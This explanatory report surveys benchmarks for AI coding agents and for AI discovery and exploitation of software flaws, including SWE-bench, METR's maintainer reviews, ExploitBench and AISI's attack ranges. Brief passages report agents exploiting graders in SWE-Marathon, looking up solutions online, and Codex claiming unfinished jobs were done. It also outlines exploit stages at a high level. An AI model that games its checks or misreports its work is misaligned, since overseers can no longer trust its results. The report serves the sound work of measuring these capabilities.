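The top score of 80.3% suggests a problem. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 72.6%. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks. Weak tests account for about 30 of the 200, so they can explain at most about 30 of these passes. In the other cases, either the model guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or the reviewers were wrong to call the task broken. OpenAI had earlier found some signs that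 models remembered SWE-bench Pro tasks, though fewer than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of technical work. The agent works in a terminal, typing commands to a computer, and may have to train a model, configure a server or recover data. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of each task: a written instruction, a sandbox with the necessary files and programs, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows the task is possible.

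People write terminal tasks specifically for the benchmark, so the instructions and tests can match from the start. The tests in SWE-bench came from programmers who were checking their own fixes and had no reason to allow for others. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that terminal tasks often differ from what developers do in practice, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine work.

*Terminal-Bench* (2026), the conference paper on version 2.0, reports scores below 65% on 89 tasks. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, later reached 83.8% on version 2.1, with the other leading models close behind. The Terminal-Bench team assembled 74 harder tasks for version 3.0. In the team's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% with Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, and Fable 5 solved 33.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the project's sponsors. The new version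 separates models more clearly, with Fable 5 leading Claude Opus 4.8 by 12.7 points, compared with 4.9 on version 2.1.

Before the team accepts a task, it runs the reference solution, several leading agents, and an agent that tries to cheat. The tests run in a separate sandbox that the agent can't reach. The team lets agents use the internet but instructs them not to search for solutions to the task, which it says is surprisingly effective.

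The Terminal-Bench team released version 4.0 in August 2026 to fix problems in version 3.0. The team corrected 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that every current model solved in all five attempts. *Agentic Coding*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the sponsors, gives the new total as 66 tasks. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach.

The team also adopted a rule for numbering versions. The first number changes when the tasks or the agent's working conditions change, and evaluators must then run their agents again. The second number changes when only the grading changes, and evaluators can regrade the saved results. A change to the third number doesn't affect scores. The rule lets the team correct mistakes while showing readers which scores are comparable. For example, the 34% scores from version 3.0 can't be compared with a score from version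 4.0.

### Private code and whole projects

Private code is one protection against memorised answers. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from companies that licensed their code to Specific Labs, which ran the test itself in September 2026. The tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Each of the eight combinations of model and scaffold had 80 runs across the ten tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. With so few tasks, this result is at most a rough indication. An eleventh task that Fable 5.1 always solved would raise its score to 44.4%. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for flaws like those OpenAI found in the public ones.

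Other tests require much more work per task. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks in software and related fields. The average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. The leading agents solve fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the grader to avoid the intended work, even though the designers had reviewed their tests with such attempts in mind.

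Some researchers have asked models to build entire products. In a report in METR's *Notes*, a collection of the organisation's informal research, Nikola Jurkovic describes two runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to rebuild the commercial card games Slay the Spire and Balatro as text programs. Hidden tests like SWE-bench's are hard to use for such work because the agent designs the program and names its parts, so graders have to rely more on the program's external behaviour.

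### Would maintainers accept the code?

Besides passing the tests, a patch to a software project should follow the project's conventions, come with its own tests and documentation, and be clear enough for other people to change later. METR (2025) compared automatic scoring, based only on whether a patch passes the hidden tests, with holistic scoring of the same work, based on whether a person could merge the patch as it stands.

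METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found that none was ready to merge. The four that had passed the developers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, and one did not implement its main function correctly.

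The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original job took. A patch that nobody would merge can therefore still save work, as long as reviewing it doesn't use up the time saved. The estimates are rough, and the staff who made them did not maintain the projects. METR used a basic scaffold, and both projects have stricter standards than most software projects.

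For a later, larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Most of these patches had passed the hidden tests. METR counted nearly all the patches that failed the tests as rejected, without having the maintainers review them.

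METR's published averages imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but produced a patch that a maintainer would merge on about 23%. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the 47 original human repairs that METR mixed in, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which raises the average to about 33% and leaves a gap of 24 points between test results and maintainers' decisions. METR concludes that, even after this correction, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

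The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for human repairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The gap would then be about 16 to 30 points, which is still large.

METR made the test easier for the agents by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. But the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks that better prompts and some feedback could solve many of the problems, so the result is weak evidence about what the models could do at their best. It is stronger evidence that a score of 60% does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues on its own.

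It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The models are also old, and as of mid-November 2026 METR had listed no repeat of the study with newer ones.

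METR also showed the maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the hidden tests. They accepted a failed patch for only one of the tasks, which suggests that the tests seldom reject good work. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. Its engineers also asked whether the tests would reject a patch that worked, while the maintainers asked whether they would merge the patch, and a working patch may still not be good enough to merge.

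### Maintainability, security and the limits of reviewers

Maintainability is how easily other programmers can understand and change the code. In METR's larger study, maintainers rejected many working patches because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. This happened more often with GPT-5 than with the Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4 produced about the same share of mergeable patches as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches often failed the tests, while more of Claude Opus 4's patches passed them and fell short only on quality. A count of merged patches would not show this progress.

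Some newer tests measure the skills behind maintainable code separately. One part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* has 90 tasks in which agents write tests for existing software. The best models score under 45% on this part, which Scale changed in July 2026 because models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had begun to look up the original solutions online. In a second part, agents restructure code without changing what it does. A third has 124 sets of technical questions about how a program works, which agents can answer only by running the program and following its behaviour across several files. According to Scale Labs, the best models gave fully satisfactory answers to 30% of these. Such scores measure skills at one moment, but the difficulty of maintaining a piece of code becomes clear only when someone has to change it months later.

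Security has had less attention in these evaluations. Neither METR study had a separate category for security flaws, and hidden tests check only the inputs their writers thought of. A patch for the login fault in the first section, for example, could pass both tests and still let in an attacker who sent a different input. A high score on SWE-bench or a similar test is therefore little evidence that an agent's code is safe to expose to attackers.

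Human reviewers can look for faults of this kind, but they are slow, they disagree and they miss some flaws. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the repairs that their own projects had accepted. However, they rated those repairs as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, which suggests that many rejections concerned details on which reasonable maintainers differ. Three developers checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and the later audit still found flaws in 82 of them.

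A language model can review far more patches than people can, at much lower cost. OpenAI's second audit gives some idea of how a model's judgements compare with people's. The agent-assisted review found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, and the two methods agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of the cases the agents flagged. The engineers more often found several flaws in one task, while the agents reported a single one. The reviews covered test questions, not patches, and a researcher made the final decision, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model would judge a patch on its own. METR regards this as an open question that also matters for training, because developers who can't score code quality automatically will find it harder to train models to improve it.

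## Testing the discovery and exploitation of software flaws

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets people do things its owner did not permit. Evaluators test four abilities: finding a flaw in the code, proving it is real with an input that triggers it, turning it into an exploit, and repairing it. They test these separately because an agent can be good at one and poor at the next. For the login fault in the first section, the proof and the exploit are almost the same, since anyone who gets in with an empty password already has the access an attacker wants. In a web browser or an operating system, an agent can prove a flaw is real and still be far from able to exploit it.

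Most of the tests below concern memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. These errors are common in programs written in C and C++, and they make up more than 70% of the high-severity flaws in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. They are also easy to grade automatically, because existing tools can detect them as the program runs.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

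In a capture-the-flag task, the agent gets a small program, file or server with a deliberate weakness and succeeds if it recovers a hidden string called the flag. *Cybench* (2024) contains 40 such tasks from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The grader compares two strings, so it needs no judge and gives the same result every time. However, this check doesn't show how the agent got the flag, and it gives no partial credit. The tasks are easier than real work in one respect, because the agent knows that a weakness exists and that someone has already solved the task.

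The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 capture-the-flag tasks in four tiers of difficulty. The security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the advanced tasks, which include breaking flawed encryption and working out what disguised malware does. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tier in spring 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, solved 68.6%. The difference is within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%.

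Every leading model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the practitioner tier, so only the expert tier still showed differences between the best models. An average over all 95 tasks would hide most of the difference between GPT-5.5 and its predecessor. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the progressively harder tests the institute has built since 2023 to keep pace with the models.

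### Proving that a known flaw is real

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 real flaws that the maintainers of 188 software projects had already repaired. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source programs, meaning it feeds them huge numbers of random inputs and records which ones cause errors.

The agent gets the code from before the flaw was repaired, a short description of the flaw, and a working copy of the program. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can try inputs and read the program's response. The grader then runs the input on two copies of the program, one from before the repair and one from after. Both copies contain sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if its input sets off a sanitizer in the old copy but not in the new one.

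This is the main setting of four. In the hardest, the agent has to find a flaw without a description. In the easiest, it gets the description, the fix and a record of where the program crashes, much like an attacker who studies a published fix to target people who have not installed it.

Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. In the original study, GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of the flaws with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it, but both figures are now out of date.

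CyberGym's grader gives an agent no credit for triggering a different, equally real flaw if that flaw is still there after the repair. Sanitizers also miss whole classes of mistakes. For instance, a sanitizer would never detect the login fault, because it involves no misuse of memory. A pass doesn't show how dangerous the flaw is.

A single pass rate doesn't show why agents fail either. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a smaller skill needed both to find a flaw and to prove it. The agent gets the source code of a real program and one branch in it, a point where a condition determines which of two paths the program takes. It has to write an input that makes the program reach that point and take the chosen path. The 60 tasks come from 16 programs. A fuzzer had already reached every target branch, so each task is possible.

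The grader distinguishes between an agent that never reaches the right function and one that reaches it without meeting the condition. In one mode the agent works only from the code, and in the other it can also get feedback on how close its input has come. Seven models ran in both modes with the same scaffold. On average, they reached the right function in 62.6% of attempts without feedback, and 30.8% of those attempts also met the condition, for a pass rate of 19.3%. With feedback, the shares rose to 75.2% and 48.4%, for a pass rate of 36.4%. Even with feedback, more attempts reached the function but failed to meet the condition (163) than failed to reach the function (104).

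Qwen3.8-Max had the highest pass rate with feedback, at 55.0%. All the models came from four Chinese developers, and each model had one attempt per task, so this figure doesn't measure what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Success on SWE-Test is only indirect evidence of skill at finding flaws, because the code at most branches is correct.

### Why a crash is not an exploit

A crash shows that an input can put a program into a state its programmers did not intend, and it may let an attacker shut the program down. To take over the program, the attacker has to control which part of memory changes and what it changes to, then use that control to make the program run instructions the attacker chooses. Modern software has defences against each of these steps. One is to place code and data at random locations so the attacker does not know where they are. Another is a sandbox inside the program,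 which keeps damage in one area of memory from spreading to the rest. A fuzzer can cause crashes with random inputs, but using a crash to take control of the program requires detailed knowledge of how the program arranges its memory.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets between these two points. Its 41 bugs, all reported since 2024, are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome. The agent gets the flawed source code, a description of the bug and the official fix. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool call. V8's defences stay on, as in a real browser.

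Lee and Brumley group the 16 stages into five tiers. In the lowest tier, the agent only has to make V8 run the code that the repair changed. In the second, it has to trigger the flaw, so that the flawed version behaves differently from the repaired one. In the third, it gains limited control over memory inside V8's sandbox, and in the fourth it gets past the sandbox. In the highest tier, it redirects the program's execution and finally runs its own code.

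The grader is a program that checks each stage, with no human or language model as judge. For the middle and upper stages, it sets a challenge with random values, for example a secret number that the agent's program can return only if it can read the part of memory that holds it. The grader repeats the challenge three times, each with a different memory layout, and the agent must pass every time. In the main experiment, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses that would have worked in at most one layout, and none earned credit by using them.

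The table covers some of the models. For each of the lower four tiers, it gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which a model reached at least one stage. For the top tier, it gives the number on which the model reached the last stage. A stage counts if the model reached it in any of three runs.

| Model | Ran the changed code | Triggered the flaw | Limited control inside the sandbox | Control beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code | Mean cost per run |
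|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

Mythos Preview triggered the flaw in 37 cases and GPT-5.5 in 27, but Mythos Preview completed the last stage in 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. A test that stopped at triggering the flaw would therefore have shown only a moderate lead. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one bug when it worked in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The weaker models did not usually fail for lack of turns, since their runs stalled with widely varying amounts of the budget left.

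ExploitBench does not measure discovery, because the agent starts with the repair, which points to the flaw and often includes a test that triggers it. For the same reason, reaching the lowest tier is weak evidence of skill. All the evidence comes from one engine, V8. The grader's crash checks often miss bugs that make V8 produce wrong code without misusing memory, and exploits that work only some of the time get no credit. A top score doesn't show that the exploit would work on another version of the browser or escape notice on a real computer.

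### Exploits across many programs

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software but gives less detail about each attempt. It has 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the code, a description and an input that already triggers the flaw, but not the repair. It therefore does not have to find the flaw or prove that it exists. The agent has two hours to obtain a flag that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have.

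In the main experiment, the usual defences and the safeguards that AI companies put on their models were off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. Only Mythos Preview, with 12, and GPT-5.5, with 22, solved more than one kernel task.

GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags and Mythos Preview 226, but not always by exploiting the intended flaw. In the other cases, the agent most often exploited a more useful flaw it had noticed near the one it was given. To count only exploits of the intended flaw, the researchers had other AI agents judge the transcripts, and they checked these judges against human labels on 58 transcripts. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans every time, while one built on Claude Opus 4.6 twice wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw. The Mythos Preview runs had only a Claude judge, so the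 model's total of 157 may be slightly too high.

The stricter count is necessary for judging how serious a particular flaw is. The flags are at least as relevant for estimating what an attacker could do with the model, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues then turned on the standard defences and reran each agent on the tasks it had solved. The number of tasks solved fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5. The defences stopped most of the exploits, but a defender could not rely on them alone.

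Mythos Preview's 17% success rate also understates its ability by an unknown amount. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody has a full set of working exploits to show which. Across all the experiments, including some six-hour runs, agents solved 239 tasks. Each agent had only one attempt in the main experiment, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6 (7 against 15), often because it decided early that a flaw could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks.

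### The whole chain, including repair

An agent that works alone on unfamiliar software has to do these jobs one after another. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the success rate falls from one job to the next. Its benchmark, AgentXploit-Bench, has 72 publicly reported flaws in 12 open-source projects for building AI agents. Many are mistakes in logic, such as a function that sends a user's password to any web address it receives. A program outside the agent's control checks whether each attack had the specified effect.

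The benchmark has three modes. In analysis-only mode, the agent reads the code and reports where an attacker could get in and what harm would follow. The researchers' own system, which pairs an agent that searches the code with one that attacks it, found 71.8% of the known flaws. In exploit-only mode, the attacking agent was given a description of the flaw and succeeded 88.0% of the time. In the third mode, the pair had to both find and exploit the flaw without a description, and succeeded 59.3% of the time. This is close to the roughly 63% (71.8% × 88.0%) expected if the two abilities were independent. Of the 29 failures in the first full run, 20 happened because the system never found the flaw.

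Codex, working alone with the same underlying model, succeeded on 38.4% of the flaws, or 46.3% with a matching token budget. In 92 of its 216 runs at the normal budget, it declared the job finished when it had not succeeded. Nearly a third of the flaws come from one project on which both systems did unusually well. Without that project, the success rates in the first run were 28% for Codex and 48% for the other system.

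*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) also tests repair. The agent receives one of 920 flawed programs, with no description of the flaw, and must find the flaw, write an input that triggers it, and produce a patch. The grader confirms that the input works, applies the patch, checks that the same input no longer triggers the flaw, and runs the project's own tests, as SWE-bench does. Without those tests, an agent could pass by deleting the feature that contained the flaw. Experts reviewed the tests and rejected 26% of the candidate tasks at that stage, some because the tests did not adequately cover the affected code.

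Agents were good at repairing flaws and much worse at finding and proving them, perhaps because of how much code they had to search. A typical project has about 613,000 lines, while a typical official repair changes seven lines in one file. Once an agent has an input and a crash report, it knows roughly where to look.

The grader can still accept a bad repair, because a patch may block one input that triggers the flaw but not another. Human programmers also make this mistake. While testing agents on CyberGym, Wang, Shi and colleagues found 17 official repairs that had not fully removed the flaw.

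### Flaws that nobody knew about

In all the tests described so far, the evaluators knew at least one flaw in each program. When an agent searches current software for new flaws, evaluators have no list of flaws to check its findings against. The US defence research agency DARPA partly solved this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair flaws automatically, by planting flaws in real open-source code. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the finalists' systems had found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that were already in the code. Evaluators can calculate what share of the planted flaws a system found, but these flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

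Google's Big Sleep, an agent from its DeepMind laboratory and its Project Zero security team, searches for naturally occurring software flaws. Its first published find, in November 2024, was a memory error in the database program SQLite, which the developers fixed before it reached an official release. Google announced 20 more finds in August 2025. It said the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without help, but a human expert checked every report before it went to the maintainers.

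Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a 2026 programme built on Claude Mythos Preview, reported a flaw that had been in the video library FFmpeg for sixteen years. Shi, Lin and colleagues recount that fuzzers had run the faulty line more than five million times without detecting the error. This is evidence that an agent can find flaws that older tools miss, but a single find does not show how often the agent succeeds or how many false alarms it also produced.

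Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real. They usually start by running the triggering input on a clean copy of the latest version of the software. They then have to decide whether the behaviour is a security problem, because some crashes are harmless and some odd behaviour is intended. An agent that can't produce a triggering input leaves all of this work to the maintainers. How maintainers respond to a report is further evidence of whether the flaw is real. By the time Wang, Shi and colleagues published the results of their own search for new flaws, maintainers had patched 10 of them, and four had received CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue.

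The next step is to remove duplicates. One mistake in the code can cause crashes in many places, and several agents may report the same mistake. Comparing the crash reports catches many duplicates, but checking whether one repair removes both problems is more reliable. In a third mode of SWE-Test, five models searched 11 programs for 12 hours each. People confirmed 18 detections, which the researchers traced to 13 different bugs using the maintainers' reports and repairs.

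Finally, someone rates the flaw's severity. The most common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and how much harm would follow. These ratings rely on judgement, and experts can be wrong about what is possible. Lee and Brumley report cases in which Mythos Preview gained far more control from a V8 bug than experienced researchers had expected. A working exploit is better evidence of severity than an estimate, though the lack of one is only weak evidence that a flaw is harmless.

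### Precision, recall and the meaning of a count

Precision is the share of an agent's findings that are real, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds. Suppose testers plant ten flaws in a program and an agent files twelve reports. Six reports describe different planted flaws, two are duplicates of those six, one describes a real flaw that nobody planted, and three are false alarms. Removing the duplicates leaves ten findings, of which seven are real, so precision is 70%. The agent found six of the ten planted flaws, so its recall on the planted flaws is 60%.

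If the grader knew only the planted flaws, it would count the extra discovery as a false alarm and put precision at 60%. The true recall is unknown because it depends on how many natural flaws the program contains. If there were ten, the agent found seven of twenty flaws, or 35%. The agent can also trade precision for recall by reporting weaker suspicions. It might then report thirty findings, including nine planted flaws and two natural ones, which would raise its recall on the planted flaws to 90% but lower its precision to 37%.

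Liang, Qiu and colleagues met the same difficulty when they checked all five findings that their system reported for one project. Two were real flaws within the scope of the benchmark, one was a real problem outside it, and two were false alarms. Precision was 40% or 60%, depending on whether the problem outside the benchmark counts as correct. Five findings are far too few for a general estimate, but the example shows that a recall score leaves out false alarms and real problems outside the benchmark.

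For the same reasons, a headline such as "the agent found 20 flaws" is not very informative. One agent might find 20 real flaws in 2 million lines of code for $10,000 and file 25 reports, while another finds 20 in 200 million lines for $1 million and files 400 reports. The cost per flaw is $500 for the first agent and $50,000 for the second. If each false alarm takes an hour to check, the first wastes five hours of the maintainers' time and the second wastes 380. For the comparison to be fair, both agents must also have searched similar code, because flaws are easier to find in a neglected program than in one that fuzzers and human experts have examined for years.

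### Several tests together: the assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot planned to release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines ExploitBench with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards that would have caused the US models in the comparison to refuse. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

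Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3's whole score came from partial progress, because it never reached the last stage, running its own code, on any of the 41 bugs. GLM-5.2 never reached that stage either, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most capable models reached it on 20 bugs on average. With only 41 bugs, a result of zero is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar bugs.

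On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. This is consistent with its weaker result on ExploitBench, because V8 is among the best-defended programs in wide use, while the simulated network has no active defenders and contains a path that its designers put there for the attacker. Together, the two tests show that Kimi K3 can carry out an attack on a small and poorly defended target but is much less capable against hardened software.

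The institutes also published a combined score for each model's overall cyber ability. Kimi K3's score is based on ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. The other models' scores draw on more tasks and on other kinds of cyber work. The institutes therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but that margin can't show how the model would have done on skills they did not test. For this reason, the separate results are better evidence about Kimi K3 than its combined score.

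## Testing attacks on simulated networks

The Last Ones, the 32-step test that AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an attacker has to chain many steps to reach a goal. A capture-the-flag task covers only one such step. AISI points out that real attacks combine dozens of steps across several machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. The attacker has to remember what it has learned, decide where to go next and recover from its mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own errors.

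Models with similar scores on single tasks can also differ greatly on attacks with many steps. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on separate network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The chain model from the section on planning may partly explain this, since an agent that succeeds at 94% of steps has only about a 14% chance of getting through 32 in a row. This calculation is only an illustration, because the range's steps are probably harder than Irregular's tasks.

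### How a range is built

Designers first set up the network's machines, called hosts, and the services that run on them. The Last Ones has about 20 hosts. AISI's specialists arranged the weaknesses in a sequence, so that each step of the attack prepares for the next.

Evaluators then choose where the attacker starts and what it has to achieve. In The Last Ones, the agent already has access to the network and works from a machine with standard security tools. It has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Because the agent starts with network access, the test doesn't measure whether it could have broken in from outside.

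Designers also need a way to score attempts that fall short. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones, which evaluators use to track progress towards the goal. AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reach the end. The average is a poor description of a typical run for Claude Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps in its first ten runs. Three of those runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

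Designers of a simulated network also choose which defences to include. The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. An agent can keep trying things without anyone shutting it out, which makes the range easier to attack than a well-run network of the same size.

Evaluators limit the length of a run, usually with a token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens. This is far more than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold condenses earlier parts of the run to let the agent continue.

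### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference, but the later version also solved a range that no model had solved before.

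An earlier report of AISI's tests gives GPT-5.5 2 successes in 10 runs, and a later one gives it 3 in 10. The newer checkpoint explains the change for Mythos Preview, but the reason for GPT-5.5's extra success is unclear. The difference matters little because it is only one run.

In May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. This range is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. The April version had failed to complete it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary office computing. Ranges with a fixed sequence generally have this weakness, since an agent that fails at an early step is never tested on the later ones.

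By July, the best US models were completing most of The Last Ones, which left little room to measure further improvement.

### More tokens, more steps

The number of steps an agent completes depends heavily on its token budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's two ranges. Their performance rose log-linearly with computation, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress. For example, a model that completes 8 steps with 1 million tokens and 12 with 10 million should complete about 16 with 100 million. Doubling the budget from 10 million would add only about one step.

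The researchers saw no plateau in performance at the token budgets they tested. Mythos Preview was also still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. Improvement is limited by the range's 32 steps, but a failure at one budget is weak evidence that the model would fail at a larger one.

Token budgets also affect comparisons between old and new models. AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on The Last Ones with only 10 million tokens, so their results are comparable only with what newer models had achieved after 10 million tokens.

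### Zero Energy

AISI concluded from the April results that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models. It then built a series of harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, helped review its security architecture. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relays another outlet's summary, the NCSC's review found no complete route.

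Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network's defences. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each have a separate system of Windows accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and its machines run automated protection software.

The agent started on a machine connected to this network, with no login details for the company's Windows accounts and no internet access. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. The proof was the hash of the main administrator's password, a scrambled form of the password that the system stores. Evaluators can check a hash as easily as a flag. AISI told the agents only the objective.

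GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI thinks Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at Critical, its highest level of cyber risk.

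The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some coverage, such as the Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), says that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. That was its fastest run, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

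GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Even the fastest run probably used about 20 million, judging by its cost. If GPT-6.2 Astra had been given only the 10 million tokens that AISI once gave GPT-4o, it might not have solved the range.

AISI observed the agents forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign that the models are better at solving unfamiliar problems alone. The range may explain part of the change, since agents need to do less original research when the designers have left a route to find.

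### How the limits affect the result

The most important limit is that no person or AI system watched the network for attacks or responded to them, although protection software ran automatically. A real security team could disconnect a machine or lock an account at any point during a 15-hour run. Zero Energy therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or finish before defenders reacted.

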